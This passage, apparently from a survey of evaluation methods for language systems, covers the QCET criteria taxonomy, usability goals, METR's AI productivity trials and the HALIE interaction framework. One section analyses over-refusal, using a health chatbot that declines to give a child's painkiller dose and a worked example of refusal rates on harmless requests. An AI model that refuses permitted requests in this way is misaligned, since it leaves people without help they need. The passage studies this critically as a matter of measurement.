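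The third level separates form (how the system expresses something), content (what it expresses) and the output as a whole. Grammaticality belongs to form and coverage of topics to content, while clarity belongs to the whole, since either bad wording or muddled ideas can make a text unclear. Belz and colleagues found nearly all criteria easy to place, but coherence seems to have caused some trouble. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), a shorter and earlier account of QCET, uses coherence as its example of a property of the whole output, but gives it a code that places it under content. The longer account uses clarity as the example.

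Four frames, three types and three aspects make 36 combinations. QCET has criteria for 33 of them, because it has no feature criteria for target outputs.

A reader can classify an existing evaluation by going through the levels one by one. Novikova and colleagues (2018) collected ratings of "naturalness" for three systems that turned data into sentences. They didn't define the term, but they asked their judges, "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" When a name, a definition and a question disagree, Belz and colleagues go by the question, because that is what the judges answered. This question mentions only the output, so the frame is the output alone. It concerns a quality with one good end and no countable errors, so the type is goodness. Both wording and meaning could reveal a non-native speaker, so the aspect is the whole output. These choices lead to the criterion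 Native Speaker Likeness. Naturalness would need an external frame, because whether a remark is natural depends on the situation. For example, a native speaker could ask whether your bank account is overdrawn, but the question would be unnatural while explaining a recipe.

Developers can use the same levels to turn a vague goal into specific criteria. Belz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants short summaries of the accommodation on a booking site, with good language, the main selling points and few mistakes. Kamath and colleagues (2024) evaluated such a system using grammaticality for the language, informativeness and clarity for the selling points, and two criteria for mistakes, covering added information and inconsistency with the original description. Humanlikeness would also have suited the language goal, and it is a different criterion from grammaticality because a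 summary can be grammatical without sounding as if a person wrote it. QCET narrows the options, but the company still has to decide what it means by good language.

### From 204 names to 111 criteria

QCET is based on a survey of text-generation research by Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*. They screened 578 papers from two conference series and found 165 with human evaluations, published between 2000 and 2019. These papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria and used 204 names for the criteria. The researchers grouped the evaluations by what each seemed to assess, using any definitions and questions they could find, and gave each group a standard name. This left 71 criteria, so about two thirds of the names did not reflect a real difference.

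The papers used the name "fluency" for 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria. It was one of the most common names, but after the researchers regrouped the 478 evaluations, only 17 assessed fluency by itself, compared with 39 each for grammaticality and usefulness for a task.

The count of 71 criteria depends on difficult judgments. Of the 478 evaluations, 279 came without a definition of the criterion and 311 without the question put to the judges. When nine of the researchers separately classified evaluations from the same small set of papers, their agreement on the criterion was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The five who agreed best with the others reached 0.25. Some of the disagreement arose because one person chose a single criterion where another chose several, which lowers the score sharply. The researchers improved their instructions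 before the final round but did not test agreement again. They describe the 71 criteria as a first step towards a standard set, not yet ready for others to use as is.

Belz and colleagues then reorganised the list and added criteria that seemed to be missing, keeping only those with at least one example in the literature, which brought the total to 92. They then surveyed 120 randomly selected papers published between 2022 and 2024 at a leading conference on natural language processing (NLP), covering both automatic metrics and human judgments. Among 455 uses of criteria, they found 19 criteria that the list did not cover, bringing the total to 111 (114 in the shorter account). They regard the small number of additions as strong evidence that the list covers the criteria researchers use.

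Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found further gaps in QCET in a much larger survey, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* They used language models to extract information from papers published between 2020 and 2025 and to sort 7,418 differently worded criteria into QCET. They added six criteria: absence of toxic or harmful content, absence of bias, engagingness, empathy, creativity and appropriateness of refusals. Two people checked a sample of 155 placements and gave them average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5.

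However, the language models sorted the criteria by name alone, without their definitions or the questions put to the judges. Howcroft and colleagues had found "fluency" used with 15 different meanings, so sorting by name cannot reliably show how often researchers assess each existing criterion. The evidence for the six gaps is stronger, because names such as "refusal" and "empathy" had no obvious place in QCET.

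Automatic metrics often have a precise formula but no stated criterion. Yang and colleagues had two people read 50 papers, which together mentioned 183 metrics. In only 21% of cases, both readers found that the paper stated what the metric was supposed to measure. The figure was 12% for BLEU, which scores a text by how much its wording overlaps with reference texts. A higher BLEU score means that a text's wording is closer to the references, but a developer still needs a reason to think this makes the text better.

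### What a descriptive list can justify

Belz and colleagues call their approach descriptive because it records how researchers evaluate systems instead of prescribing how they should. It can support claims about practice, such as that two papers assess the same thing under different names, but it cannot show that a common criterion is worth measuring or that a rare one is unimportant. Their list of criteria also omits whatever researchers have neglected, because each one needs a published example, although anyone can add a criterion once an example appears.

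Belz and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that a prescriptive list would be hard to justify objectively, because it would rest on theories from outside NLP at best and on personal opinion at worst. That is a good reason to start from practice, but Howcroft and colleagues also wanted to connect criteria to established research in other fields, such as work on readability. Without such a connection, researchers who use a standard name can be sure they are talking about the same thing, but they have no further reason to care about it. The developer of the health chatbot would have to find that reason in the chatbot's purpose.

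### Three goals from the definition of usability

Ma and colleagues use a much coarser scheme. They sort evaluations by three design goals, which they take from the definition of usability by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO):

- **Effectiveness** is how accurately and completely users achieve specified goals, and whether they do so without negative consequences.
- **Efficiency** concerns the resources needed, such as time and mental effort.
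- **Satisfaction** covers the positive attitudes, emotions and comfort that result from using the system.

A single study can measure effectiveness, efficiency, and satisfaction. Petridis and colleagues (2023) tested AngleKindling, a tool that suggests story angles, with 12 professional journalists. They counted the angles worth pursuing (effectiveness), asked about mental demand (efficiency), and asked how helpful the tool seemed (satisfaction).

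Most QCET criteria would come under effectiveness, since they concern how good the output is. Belz and colleagues leave efficiency to a separate taxonomy, but by "efficiency" they mean computing power, memory and processing time. QCET does include the user's time, as Task Completion Speed. Its version of user satisfaction is narrower than ISO's, because it applies only when the systems are identical except for their outputs. If people like one chatbot more because it has a better chat window, that preference counts towards satisfaction in Ma and colleagues' scheme but falls outside QCET.

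A system that does better on one goal may do worse on another. Ma and colleagues give the example of fully automated decisions, which may be more efficient but which people may trust less. Suppose a thorough version of the health chatbot asks many questions, and 90% of its users choose the right course of action after an average of ten minutes. With a quick version, 85% do so after four minutes. The thorough version is more effective and the quick one more efficient, so the developer has to decide how much a minute is worth. If every minute costs *c* percentage points, the overall scores are:

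thorough version: 90 − 10*c*

quick version: 85 − 4*c*

These are equal when *c* is 5/6, or about 0.83. The thorough version is better if the developer would give up less than 0.83 points of accuracy to save a minute, and the quick one is better if the developer would give up more. Experiments on the two versions can't determine the right value of *c*.

A formula like this also lets enough speed make up for any amount of bad advice. The developer could instead set a minimum for accuracy and compare speed only among versions that reach it.

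### A companion, a tutor and a refusal

A companion chatbot could be enjoyable and still leave people lonelier. There is good evidence that people enjoy such chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,028 UK adults. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less likely to seek a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned participants to different versions, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, with no detectable difference in helpfulness (0.2 points). People with relationship-seeking versions also felt sadder when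 conversations ended. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health.

Evidence that companions make people lonelier is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and linked sustained companionship with a chatbot to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. But a survey cannot fully rule out that people already withdrawing from others turned to the chatbot more. In a randomized trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), three weeks with a companion had no significant effect on loneliness compared with playing word games.

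If a companion did have this effect, the three usability goals would show the conflict fairly well. Enjoyment counts as satisfaction and loneliness as a negative consequence, so satisfaction would rise while effectiveness fell. In QCET, enjoyment comes under user satisfaction, a goodness criterion. Loneliness would come under Effect on User Emotion, and seeing friends less often under Effect on User Behaviour. Both are features, so the evaluator has to specify that less loneliness is better. A developer who measured only engagement would conclude from Kirk and colleagues' results that the product had improved, although the participants did not find it more helpful.

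A tutor that speeds up homework but reduces learning is effective and efficient if the user's goal is to finish tonight's exercises, but ineffective if the goal is to pass next month's exam. ISO's definition refers to "specified" goals, so the verdict depends on who specifies them, and a student may specify different goals from a teacher.

Learning is also hard to place in QCET. Howcroft and colleagues had a broad criterion for effects on the reader, with how much a user learnt as one example. In QCET, Belz and colleagues have separate criteria for effects on behaviour, emotion, opinion and stance, but none for learning. The nearest is probably Understandability, which researchers often test with comprehension questions. But a student can understand an explanation today and still be unable to solve a similar problem alone next week. The *StudentBench* trial avoided this difficulty by testing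 students again without the tutor and counting a tutor as better if its students improved more.

The third case is a refusal that is safe but unhelpful. A parent asks the health chatbot how much of a common painkiller to give a child, and it declines to answer. The reply contains no false statements, so it scores perfectly on factual truth, but it doesn't help the parent. This conflict is hard to see in the usability goals, because completeness and the absence of negative consequences both belong to effectiveness. The refusal may not even be safe, since the parent may guess the dose.

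QCET has a criterion for whether a response is of the right type, which could cover a decision to refuse or to hand over to a human. QCET places this criterion in the frame of output relative to input. Yang and colleagues place their new criterion for refusals in the external frame and treat an inappropriate refusal as an error. The external frame seems better because judging whether an answer would be dangerous requires knowing medical facts and what the chatbot's rules allow, as well as reading the parent's message.

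Even with the right criterion, a single score can mislead. Suppose testers send a chatbot 100 dangerous requests, which it should refuse, and 900 harmless ones, which it should answer. A cautious version refuses all 100 dangerous requests and 270 harmless ones, so it responds appropriately to 730 of the 1,000, or 73%. A version that never refuses responds appropriately to 900, or 90%, even though it answers every dangerous request. Testers therefore need to report separately how often each version answers dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

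### Harm, fairness and the law

Belz and colleagues leave social, legal and ethical criteria to another taxonomy, as they do computing efficiency. Their examples are bias, adherence to regulations and responsible treatment of users. The usability goals include some of these but have no heading for others.

| Concern | QCET | Yang and colleagues' additions | Usability goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | Left to another taxonomy | Absence of toxic or harmful content | Effectiveness, if it has negative consequences for users |
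| Harm to the user | Only some effects, such as those on emotion and behaviour | None for effects on users' health or safety | Effectiveness, as a negative consequence |
| Unfairness | Left to another taxonomy | Absence of bias or stereotypes | No heading of its own |
| Breach of the law | Left to another taxonomy | None | No heading of its own |

Harmful text and harm to a person need separate rows because either can occur without the other. If the health chatbot tells someone having a heart attack to rest, the reply may be polite and contain nothing toxic. Yang and colleagues define toxic content by the output alone, so an evaluator could apply the criterion without finding out what happened to the user. It is among the ten most frequent criteria for LLM judges, but not for human judges.

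Evaluating fairness requires comparing groups, which neither an average nor a check for offensive stereotypes does. Suppose 1,000 people use the health chatbot, and 90% choose the right course of action. That could include 760 of 800 fluent English speakers (95%) but only 140 of the 200 other users (70%). An evaluator could find this difference by measuring effectiveness separately for each group, but none of the three goals requires this.

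Legal compliance is a separate question, because a system can be better than its rivals and still break the law. Belz and colleagues suggest that QCET could still help regulators. A technical standard could name the exact criterion that developers have to assess, and the regulator could then check whether they had assessed it. The standard would also have to set the result that counts as a pass. The European Commission has asked for standards on the "accuracy" of AI systems to support the EU's AI Act. QCET has separate criteria for accuracy in spelling, translation and classification, and for accuracy relative to a given source of facts, so a standard that required only "accuracy" would let developers choose among them.

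## How it is measured: effects, ratings and observations

A developer can measure the same quality criterion in several ways. To test whether the health chatbot is quick to use, for example, a researcher could time people, ask them how quick it felt, or watch where they get stuck. These methods can produce different results, even about which of two chatbots is quicker.

### From a criterion to a method

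In evaluation C, the criterion, mode and design from the formula of Belz and colleagues combine like this:

medical accuracy + doctors' opinions of one reply at a time = doctors' ratings of accuracy

doctors' ratings of accuracy + 100 replies, ten doctors and a majority vote = evaluation C

A full account of an evaluation's design would cover much more than whether it uses effects, ratings or observations. Belz and colleagues (2020) list 12 design properties, including how the researchers chose the replies, how they recruited the judges, and the exact question they asked them.

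A second team that repeats evaluation C with twenty doctors changes only the design. If it asks the doctors to choose between two chatbots' replies, it changes the mode as well. If it asks whether the replies are kind, it changes the criterion and is no longer repeating C. Belz and colleagues use these differences to define degrees of reproducibility. In the first degree everything is the same, in the second only the design differs, and in the third the mode may differ too. If a first-degree repeat gives a different result, the likely reason is chance or a mistake. In a third-degree repeat, the change of mode could also be the reason.

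### Four pairs of modes

Belz and colleagues describe the mode with three pairs of opposites. The fourth pair below comes from Ma and colleagues.

| Pair | What separates the two | Example of the first | Example of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic or extrinsic | Whether the evaluation measures an effect on something outside the system | Doctors grade a reply | Researchers check whether users choose the right course of action |
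| Objective or subjective | Whether the result is a count or measurement, or somebody's opinion | Software logs how long users take | Users rate how quick the chatbot felt |
| Absolute or relative | Whether judges see one system's output or several side by side | A doctor gives one reply a mark out of five | A doctor picks the better of two chatbots' replies |
| Quantitative or qualitative | Whether the researchers analyse numbers or other material, such as speech and behaviour | An average rating | An analysis of interviews about why users ignored the advice |

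"Subjective" and "qualitative" mean different things, though people often treat them as the same. A rating of four out of five, for example, is subjective and quantitative. A trial that compares two systems can also produce absolute results rather than relative ones. If half the participants use one chatbot and half use another, each participant's result is absolute because that person uses only one of them. A relative judgment can show that one reply is better than another even when both are bad.

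An objective measure can still be a poor one. Researchers usually ask people to rate how friendly a chatbot is, but Belz and colleagues point out that a script could count friendly words instead. The script would return the same count every time, but it would also give a good score to a chatbot that opened dangerous advice with a cheerful greeting.

LLM judges are hard to classify as subjective or objective. Their verdicts are ratings, which the 2020 paper treats as subjective. Belz and colleagues later call an assessment objective if repeated measurements agree within some margin, and an LLM judge that always gave the same verdict would meet that definition. Many judges would not meet it because, as Ma and colleagues note, LLM judges can respond differently to the same prompt. Reporting how often the verdicts changed is more informative than arguing about the label.

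### Two meanings of "extrinsic"

Ma and colleagues trace the first pair to a 1995 book by Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers, who separated criteria about a system's own objective from criteria about its role in a larger setup. Later researchers have divided the criteria differently.

For Belz and colleagues, an evaluation is extrinsic if it assesses outputs by their effect on something external, such as how well a user performs a task or how well a larger piece of software works. Everything else is intrinsic. Ma and colleagues call an evaluation intrinsic if it assesses how well a system does its designed task by set criteria, and extrinsic if it measures how the system performs in real-world scenarios with users. Applied to particular cases, the two definitions give these results:

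| Case | Belz and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answers (evaluation A) | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Decisions of people with and without the chatbot (evaluation D) | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| A usability questionnaire that users fill in | Probably intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Users' ratings of how helpful a tool was | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Advice to real patients, checked against the later diagnosis (evaluation E) | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
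| A model's summaries, judged by how well a diagnostic program works with them | Extrinsic | Not extrinsic, as there are no users |

Ma and colleagues class the System Usability Scale, a standard set of statements that users agree or disagree with, as intrinsic, although people fill it in after using the product. Belz and colleagues would probably do the same. They class users' ratings of how useful a manual was for a task as intrinsic, apparently because the ratings are opinions of the manual and not measurements of how the task went.

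The real conflict is over other ratings. Ma and colleagues classify engagement and enjoyment as extrinsic, along with journalists' ratings of the tool's helpfulness in the AngleKindling study. By the reasoning about the manual, those ratings would be intrinsic. It is also hard to see why Ma and colleagues' own scheme treats a questionnaire about usability as intrinsic but one about enjoyment as extrinsic.

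Papers that use "extrinsic" in different senses can seem to contradict each other. Suppose one reports that an extrinsic evaluation favoured a health chatbot because its users rated it 4.5 out of 5 for helpfulness, and another reports that an extrinsic evaluation found no benefit because its users made no better decisions than a control group. Both could be right, since people can find a chatbot helpful without making better decisions. Readers therefore need to know what the researchers recorded, and from whom, whichever label they chose. Below, "extrinsic" has Belz and colleagues' meaning, which separates a measured effect from somebody's opinion of that effect.

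### Early evidence that the modes come apart

Researchers were comparing intrinsic and extrinsic results long before large language models. In 2008, Belz and Gatt examined 15 systems that generated descriptions of objects. They found no significant correlation between the descriptions' intrinsic scores and how well people could use the descriptions to pick out the right object.

Work on computer-generated weather forecasts is sometimes cited alongside this, but it compares automatic metrics with people's ratings. In 2006, Belz and Reiter found that the metrics correlated highly with ratings of the forecasts' fluency and not at all with ratings of their accuracy. In 2009, Reiter and Belz similarly concluded that such metrics might be useful for judging language but not content. Metrics and ratings are both intrinsic, so these studies do not show whether either predicts what a reader does with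 a forecast.

Such old results are weak evidence of how well any particular score works today. They also do not explain why two measures disagree, because the difference may come from the criterion as well as the mode. To isolate the effect of the mode, researchers have to measure the same criterion in two modes.

### Measured time and estimated time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read). The researchers work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer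 could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The researchers estimated the change in time as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so that a negative number means AI saved time. They also adjusted for the forecast difficulty of the tasks, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

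| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| Forecasts by economists | −39% |
| Forecasts by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Result of the trial | +19% |

A task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 80 minutes with it by the developers' later estimate, but 119 minutes by the trial's result. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, but the developers' estimate of −20% is far outside that interval.

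The developers in the trial reported how long they had worked on each task, so the times, like their impressions, were self-reported. The researchers could check the times against screen recordings, and other ways of measuring the outcome gave a similar slowdown. The developers were also fairly good at predicting how long tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not.

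The developers misjudged how much difference AI made. A developer who has finished a task with AI can no longer do it for the first time without AI, so they have to guess how long that would have taken. Instead of relying on this guess, the trial used other tasks that the developers had done without AI as the comparison. User surveys often rely on the same kind of guess, for instance about how much time a chatbot saved.

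The trial also qualifies Belz and colleagues' expectation that two well-designed evaluations with the same criterion will usually agree about which system is better. Its two measures gave opposite results for the same criterion, people and tasks. Asking people to estimate the effect does not seem to be a well-designed evaluation of speed. If so, the choice of mode is part of designing an evaluation well, and researchers cannot treat it as a detail to settle after choosing the criterion.

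The developers may have had good reasons to like the tools. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. Some said working with AI took less effort, although others noticed no difference.

### What METR found later

The 19% slowdown applies to early-2025 tools used by people who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. It is not an estimate of AI's effect on programmers in general or of its current effect.

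METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI changed the time tasks took by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include no effect, but METR's main warning was that the data were missing some developers and tasks. More developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

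The missing tasks were likely to be those on which AI helped most, so METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates. It also believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. Timing tasks had also become harder, because some developers worked on other things while an AI agent did the task.

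Surveys avoid these problems but again rely on people's guesses. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth the time. METR's example is an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data, which would have taken far longer to build without AI but matters little to the project.

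METR gives some reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as people reported. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. However, the best evidence that people overestimate the time AI saves them comes from the 2025 trial, which had 16 developers. METR knew of no other study that had compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure.

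In another design, every participant uses AI, but the groups use different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. Such a trial measures the gain from a better model rather than from having AI at all. It is also somewhat less realistic than the first trial, in which developers did their own work, because everyone is given the same task.

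Two measured effects can also diverge. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software the firms produced. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review new code and sent more of it back for changes. Both measures are extrinsic, so a manager cannot tell from that label alone whether a study measured a programmer's output or the firm's.

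### What interviews and observation can establish

The main flaw in METR's second experiment was that developers did not submit some of their tasks. Those tasks did not appear in the data, so the researchers learned about them by asking developers. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", where the same work would have taken 20 hours by hand. A participant in the first trial had hinted at this problem, saying afterwards that they were unlikely to join another because they did not want to give up AI on half their work.

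Interviews can also suggest why a result came out as it did. In the first trial, developers told Becker and colleagues that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. One described a line of code that had to stay because of an old compatibility problem, which the model had no way to detect. A score can show that a tool fails on large, old projects, but its makers need an explanation like this to see what they might do about it. Similarly, ratings in the AngleKindling study showed that journalists preferred the tool to an existing one, and interviews revealed where it failed and how it could improve.

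People's explanations can be wrong too, so it helps to watch what they do. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds, using 27 activity categories. They then excluded recordings that were badly broken, that showed a developer breaking the rules on AI use, or whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%, which left 84 hours. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's work and doing nothing visible on screen.

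Some developers had complained about waiting for the AI, and one admitted to spending the time on Twitter, but the recordings showed that waiting took up only about 4% of working time when AI was allowed. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9%. Coded observation of this kind turns behaviour into numbers, so it is both qualitative and quantitative, but it cannot show what someone was thinking while the screen was idle.

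Qualitative work needs rules as much as experiments do. Researchers usually "code" their material by labeling passages of an interview or moments in a recording. In inductive coding, they read the material repeatedly, develop categories from it, and revise them until they are stable, as Becker and colleagues did with the developers' notes. In deductive coding, they define the categories before applying them, as Lee and colleagues did in a 2024 study with a rubric of five dimensions. Inductive coding is better for finding unexpected problems, while deductive coding makes it easier for several people to label material consistently.

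A rigorous report explains how the researchers chose participants and arrived at their categories, and why they selected the examples they print. Ma and colleagues criticise language technology papers that present case studies or sample outputs without such an explanation. They do not count a list of examples as qualitative analysis, since a developer could easily pick three impressive conversations out of a thousand. Researchers can also bias answers through the questions they ask. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they may have done so by often asking developers pointed questions to test their own early ideas.

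A few careful interviews can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but not how common it is. If three of twelve users say they ignored the health chatbot's advice because it sounded like a legal disclaimer, the developer has found something worth fixing. The developer can't conclude that 25% of all users feel this way, because the twelve were chosen for variety and don't represent the public. To estimate the share, the developer would have to ask a much larger and more representative group, and to find out whether a rewritten reply changes what people do, they would need another trial.

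## Judging the output and judging the interaction

Two people with chest pain consult a health chatbot, and both call an ambulance. The chatbot recommends this to one of them in its first reply. The other gets three replies about indigestion, and the chatbot recommends an ambulance only after she mentions pain in her arm. An evaluation that records only what people decided gives both conversations the top score. To tell them apart, researchers need a record of the whole exchange and a way to judge it.

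### The interaction trace

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, introduced a framework for this called HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation), which *ChatBench* later built on. It describes the use of a language-model system as a series of states and actions. A state is everything the system needs to know about the exchange at a given moment. That is mainly the text on the screen, but it includes anything stored out of sight, such as earlier conversations. An action is something the user does, such as typing a letter or clicking a button. The interaction trace is the sequence of states and actions:

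(s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), (s₃, a₃), …

Here s₁ is the first state and a₁ is what the user does in it. Rules determine how each action changes the state. Typing only changes the text in the input box. Clicking "send" queries the model, and the model's reply becomes part of the next state. The user then acts in the new state, and so on until they finish.

Writing these rules down reveals choices that don't show on the screen. Two chat windows that look alike can support very different conversations, even with the same model. In HALIE's crossword experiment, users could read their whole chat with the AI, but the model received only their latest message. If a user wrote "no, a shorter word", the model received neither the clue nor its own previous answer. In the experiment on social conversation, the model received the dialogue so far.

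A trace can also contain more than a transcript, including keystrokes, dismissed suggestions and the time of each action. If a user of the health chatbot types "I can't breathe", deletes it and sends "I feel a bit odd", the transcript contains only the second message. Neither record covers what the user does after closing the window.

### Eight kinds of measure

HALIE classifies measures by target, perspective and criterion. The target is either the final output or the process that led to it. The perspective is either first-person (the user's own judgment) or third-party (outside judges and automatic counts). The criterion is either quality or preference (attitudes such as enjoyment and satisfaction). Third parties can have preferences too, since a reader may think a story is good without liking it. "Quality" is narrower here than in QCET, which counts user satisfaction as a quality criterion.

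Two options for each distinction give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The examples below come from HALIE's experiments.

| Target | Perspective | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | First-person | Preference | How much users enjoyed working with the AI on a crossword |
| Process | First-person | Quality | How helpful users found the AI while answering quiz questions |
| Process | Third-party | Preference | How many messages users sent during a crossword, as a sign of interest |
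| Process | Third-party | Quality | How many messages users needed per quiz question |
| Output | First-person | Preference | How satisfied users were with the metaphors they wrote |
| Output | First-person | Quality | Whether users judged a summary consistent with the document |
| Output | Third-party | Preference | How interesting outside judges found the metaphors |
| **Output** | **Third-party** | **Quality** | **How many quiz answers were correct (the only cell that ordinary benchmarks occupy)** |

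The same count can belong in different cells depending on the task. In a quiz, sending many messages suggests that the AI is inefficient, while in a crossword it may mean that the user is having fun. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also classify edit distance, the number of words a user changes in the AI's text, inconsistently. Their table of metrics lists it as a third-party measure of process, but elsewhere they use it as a first-person measure for summaries and as a measure of output for metaphors. The eight cells are more useful as a checklist for designing a study than as a way to classify existing measures.

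The framework applies only when a person can influence what the model produces. The doctors in evaluation C read and grade finished replies, so they judge the output without interacting with the chatbot.

### Where the results diverged

Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 interaction traces from online workers on five tasks: chatting about a social situation, answering quiz questions, solving crosswords, correcting summaries and writing metaphors. They compared four models. TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, and Jumbo was a version of AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1. TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage had extra training to follow instructions.

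| Task and measure | TextDavinci | TextBabbage | Davinci | Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz: users' correct answers | 69% | 52% | 48% | 54% |
| Metaphors: suggestions users accepted | 51% | 56% | 71% | 68% |
| Metaphors: words changed in accepted suggestions | 4.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Metaphors: minutes per sentence | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Summaries: consistent with the document, according to outside judges | 65% | 89% | 57% | 56% |
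| Summaries: words users changed | 12.4 | 16.3 | 14.2 | 15.1 |
| Crosswords: correct letters | 63% | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Crosswords: helpfulness, rated by users out of 5 | 3.14 | 2.27 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Chat: replies specific to what the user had said | 83% | 81% | 92% | 84% |
| Chat: replies that did not put users off continuing | 91% | 88% | 91% | 87% |

The first comparison was between output and process. In the quiz, TextBabbage was the least accurate of the four models on nutrition when it answered alone, but its users tied with TextDavinci's for the best results. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the best model alone and Jumbo the worst, yet Jumbo's users did better than Davinci's. Such reversals were in the minority, and each subject had only six questions. Both figures also count correct final answers, so the two tests differ in whether a person took part, not really in whether they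 measure output or process.

The metaphor task separates output from process more clearly. Users changed almost the same number of words in the suggestions they accepted from TextDavinci and from Davinci. But they accepted only about half of TextDavinci's suggestions, compared with 71% of Davinci's, and the accepted text doesn't show the rejected suggestions. Users also seemed to work faster with Davinci, but the difference is less than twice its standard error, so chance could explain it.

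Outside judges rated TextBabbage's summaries the most consistent with the documents, by a wide margin, but users changed those summaries the most. Users changed TextDavinci's summaries the least and rated TextDavinci the most helpful. TextBabbage copied much longer passages word for word, which probably made its summaries consistent without making them good starting points. The judges rated consistency and the users rated helpfulness, so the comparison cannot show that the two groups would disagree about the same criterion.

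Users rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five crossword puzzles, but their solutions were significantly more accurate on only one. On another puzzle, users of TextDavinci and TextBabbage did worse than users of the other two models. Lee and colleagues suggest that fluent, confident mistakes seemed helpful to users. When one user asked who won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage answered "The United States". The experiment shows that users misjudged the differences between models, but it doesn't show how much any model helped, because no group solved the puzzles without AI.

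The evidence that quality and preference differ is weaker. Chat users rated TextDavinci above Davinci for making sense and seeming human, but were equally willing to continue with either. Lee and colleagues suspect that users liked Davinci's more specific replies. Given "I have a cat", TextDavinci produced five versions of "What is your cat's name?", while Davinci's five attempts varied more and included "This sentence is false." But all four models scored between 87% and 91% on willingness to continue, which left little room for differences. TextDavinci also scored higher when users rated at the end whether they would talk to the chatbot again, averaging 4.09 out of 5 to Davinci's 3.80.

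The traces also showed users changing their behaviour. In the quiz, they gradually asked fewer direct questions and more often included the possible answers in their messages. Some of Davinci's users learned to write the start of a sentence, such as "cancer is caused by", for the model to complete. In the crosswords, short messages such as "japanese car" sometimes produced sexually explicit replies. A benchmark with one complete question per item would be unlikely to reveal either pattern.

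All four models were superseded long ago, and neither Davinci nor Jumbo had the instruction training that every chatbot now gets. Lee and colleagues expected chat-oriented models to have narrowed the gap between how models perform alone and how they perform with users. Their figures therefore show that a ranking can reverse, but not how often this happens today. In *ChatBench*, GPT-4o's lead over a smaller model shrank when people used the two models, but the ranking did not reverse.

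### When a test counts as interactive

HALIE requires a human user. Xuan and colleagues drop that requirement, but their definition is stricter in another way. An evaluation is interactive if it meets three conditions:

1. The system exchanges information with something outside itself, such as a user, a tool, a software environment or another AI agent.
2. What the system encounters next depends at least partly on what it did before.
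3. That dependence matters to the judgment.

The evidence in such an evaluation is a trajectory, which is broader than HALIE's trace because it can also include the system's tool calls, the changes it made to files or accounts, and the costs it incurred.

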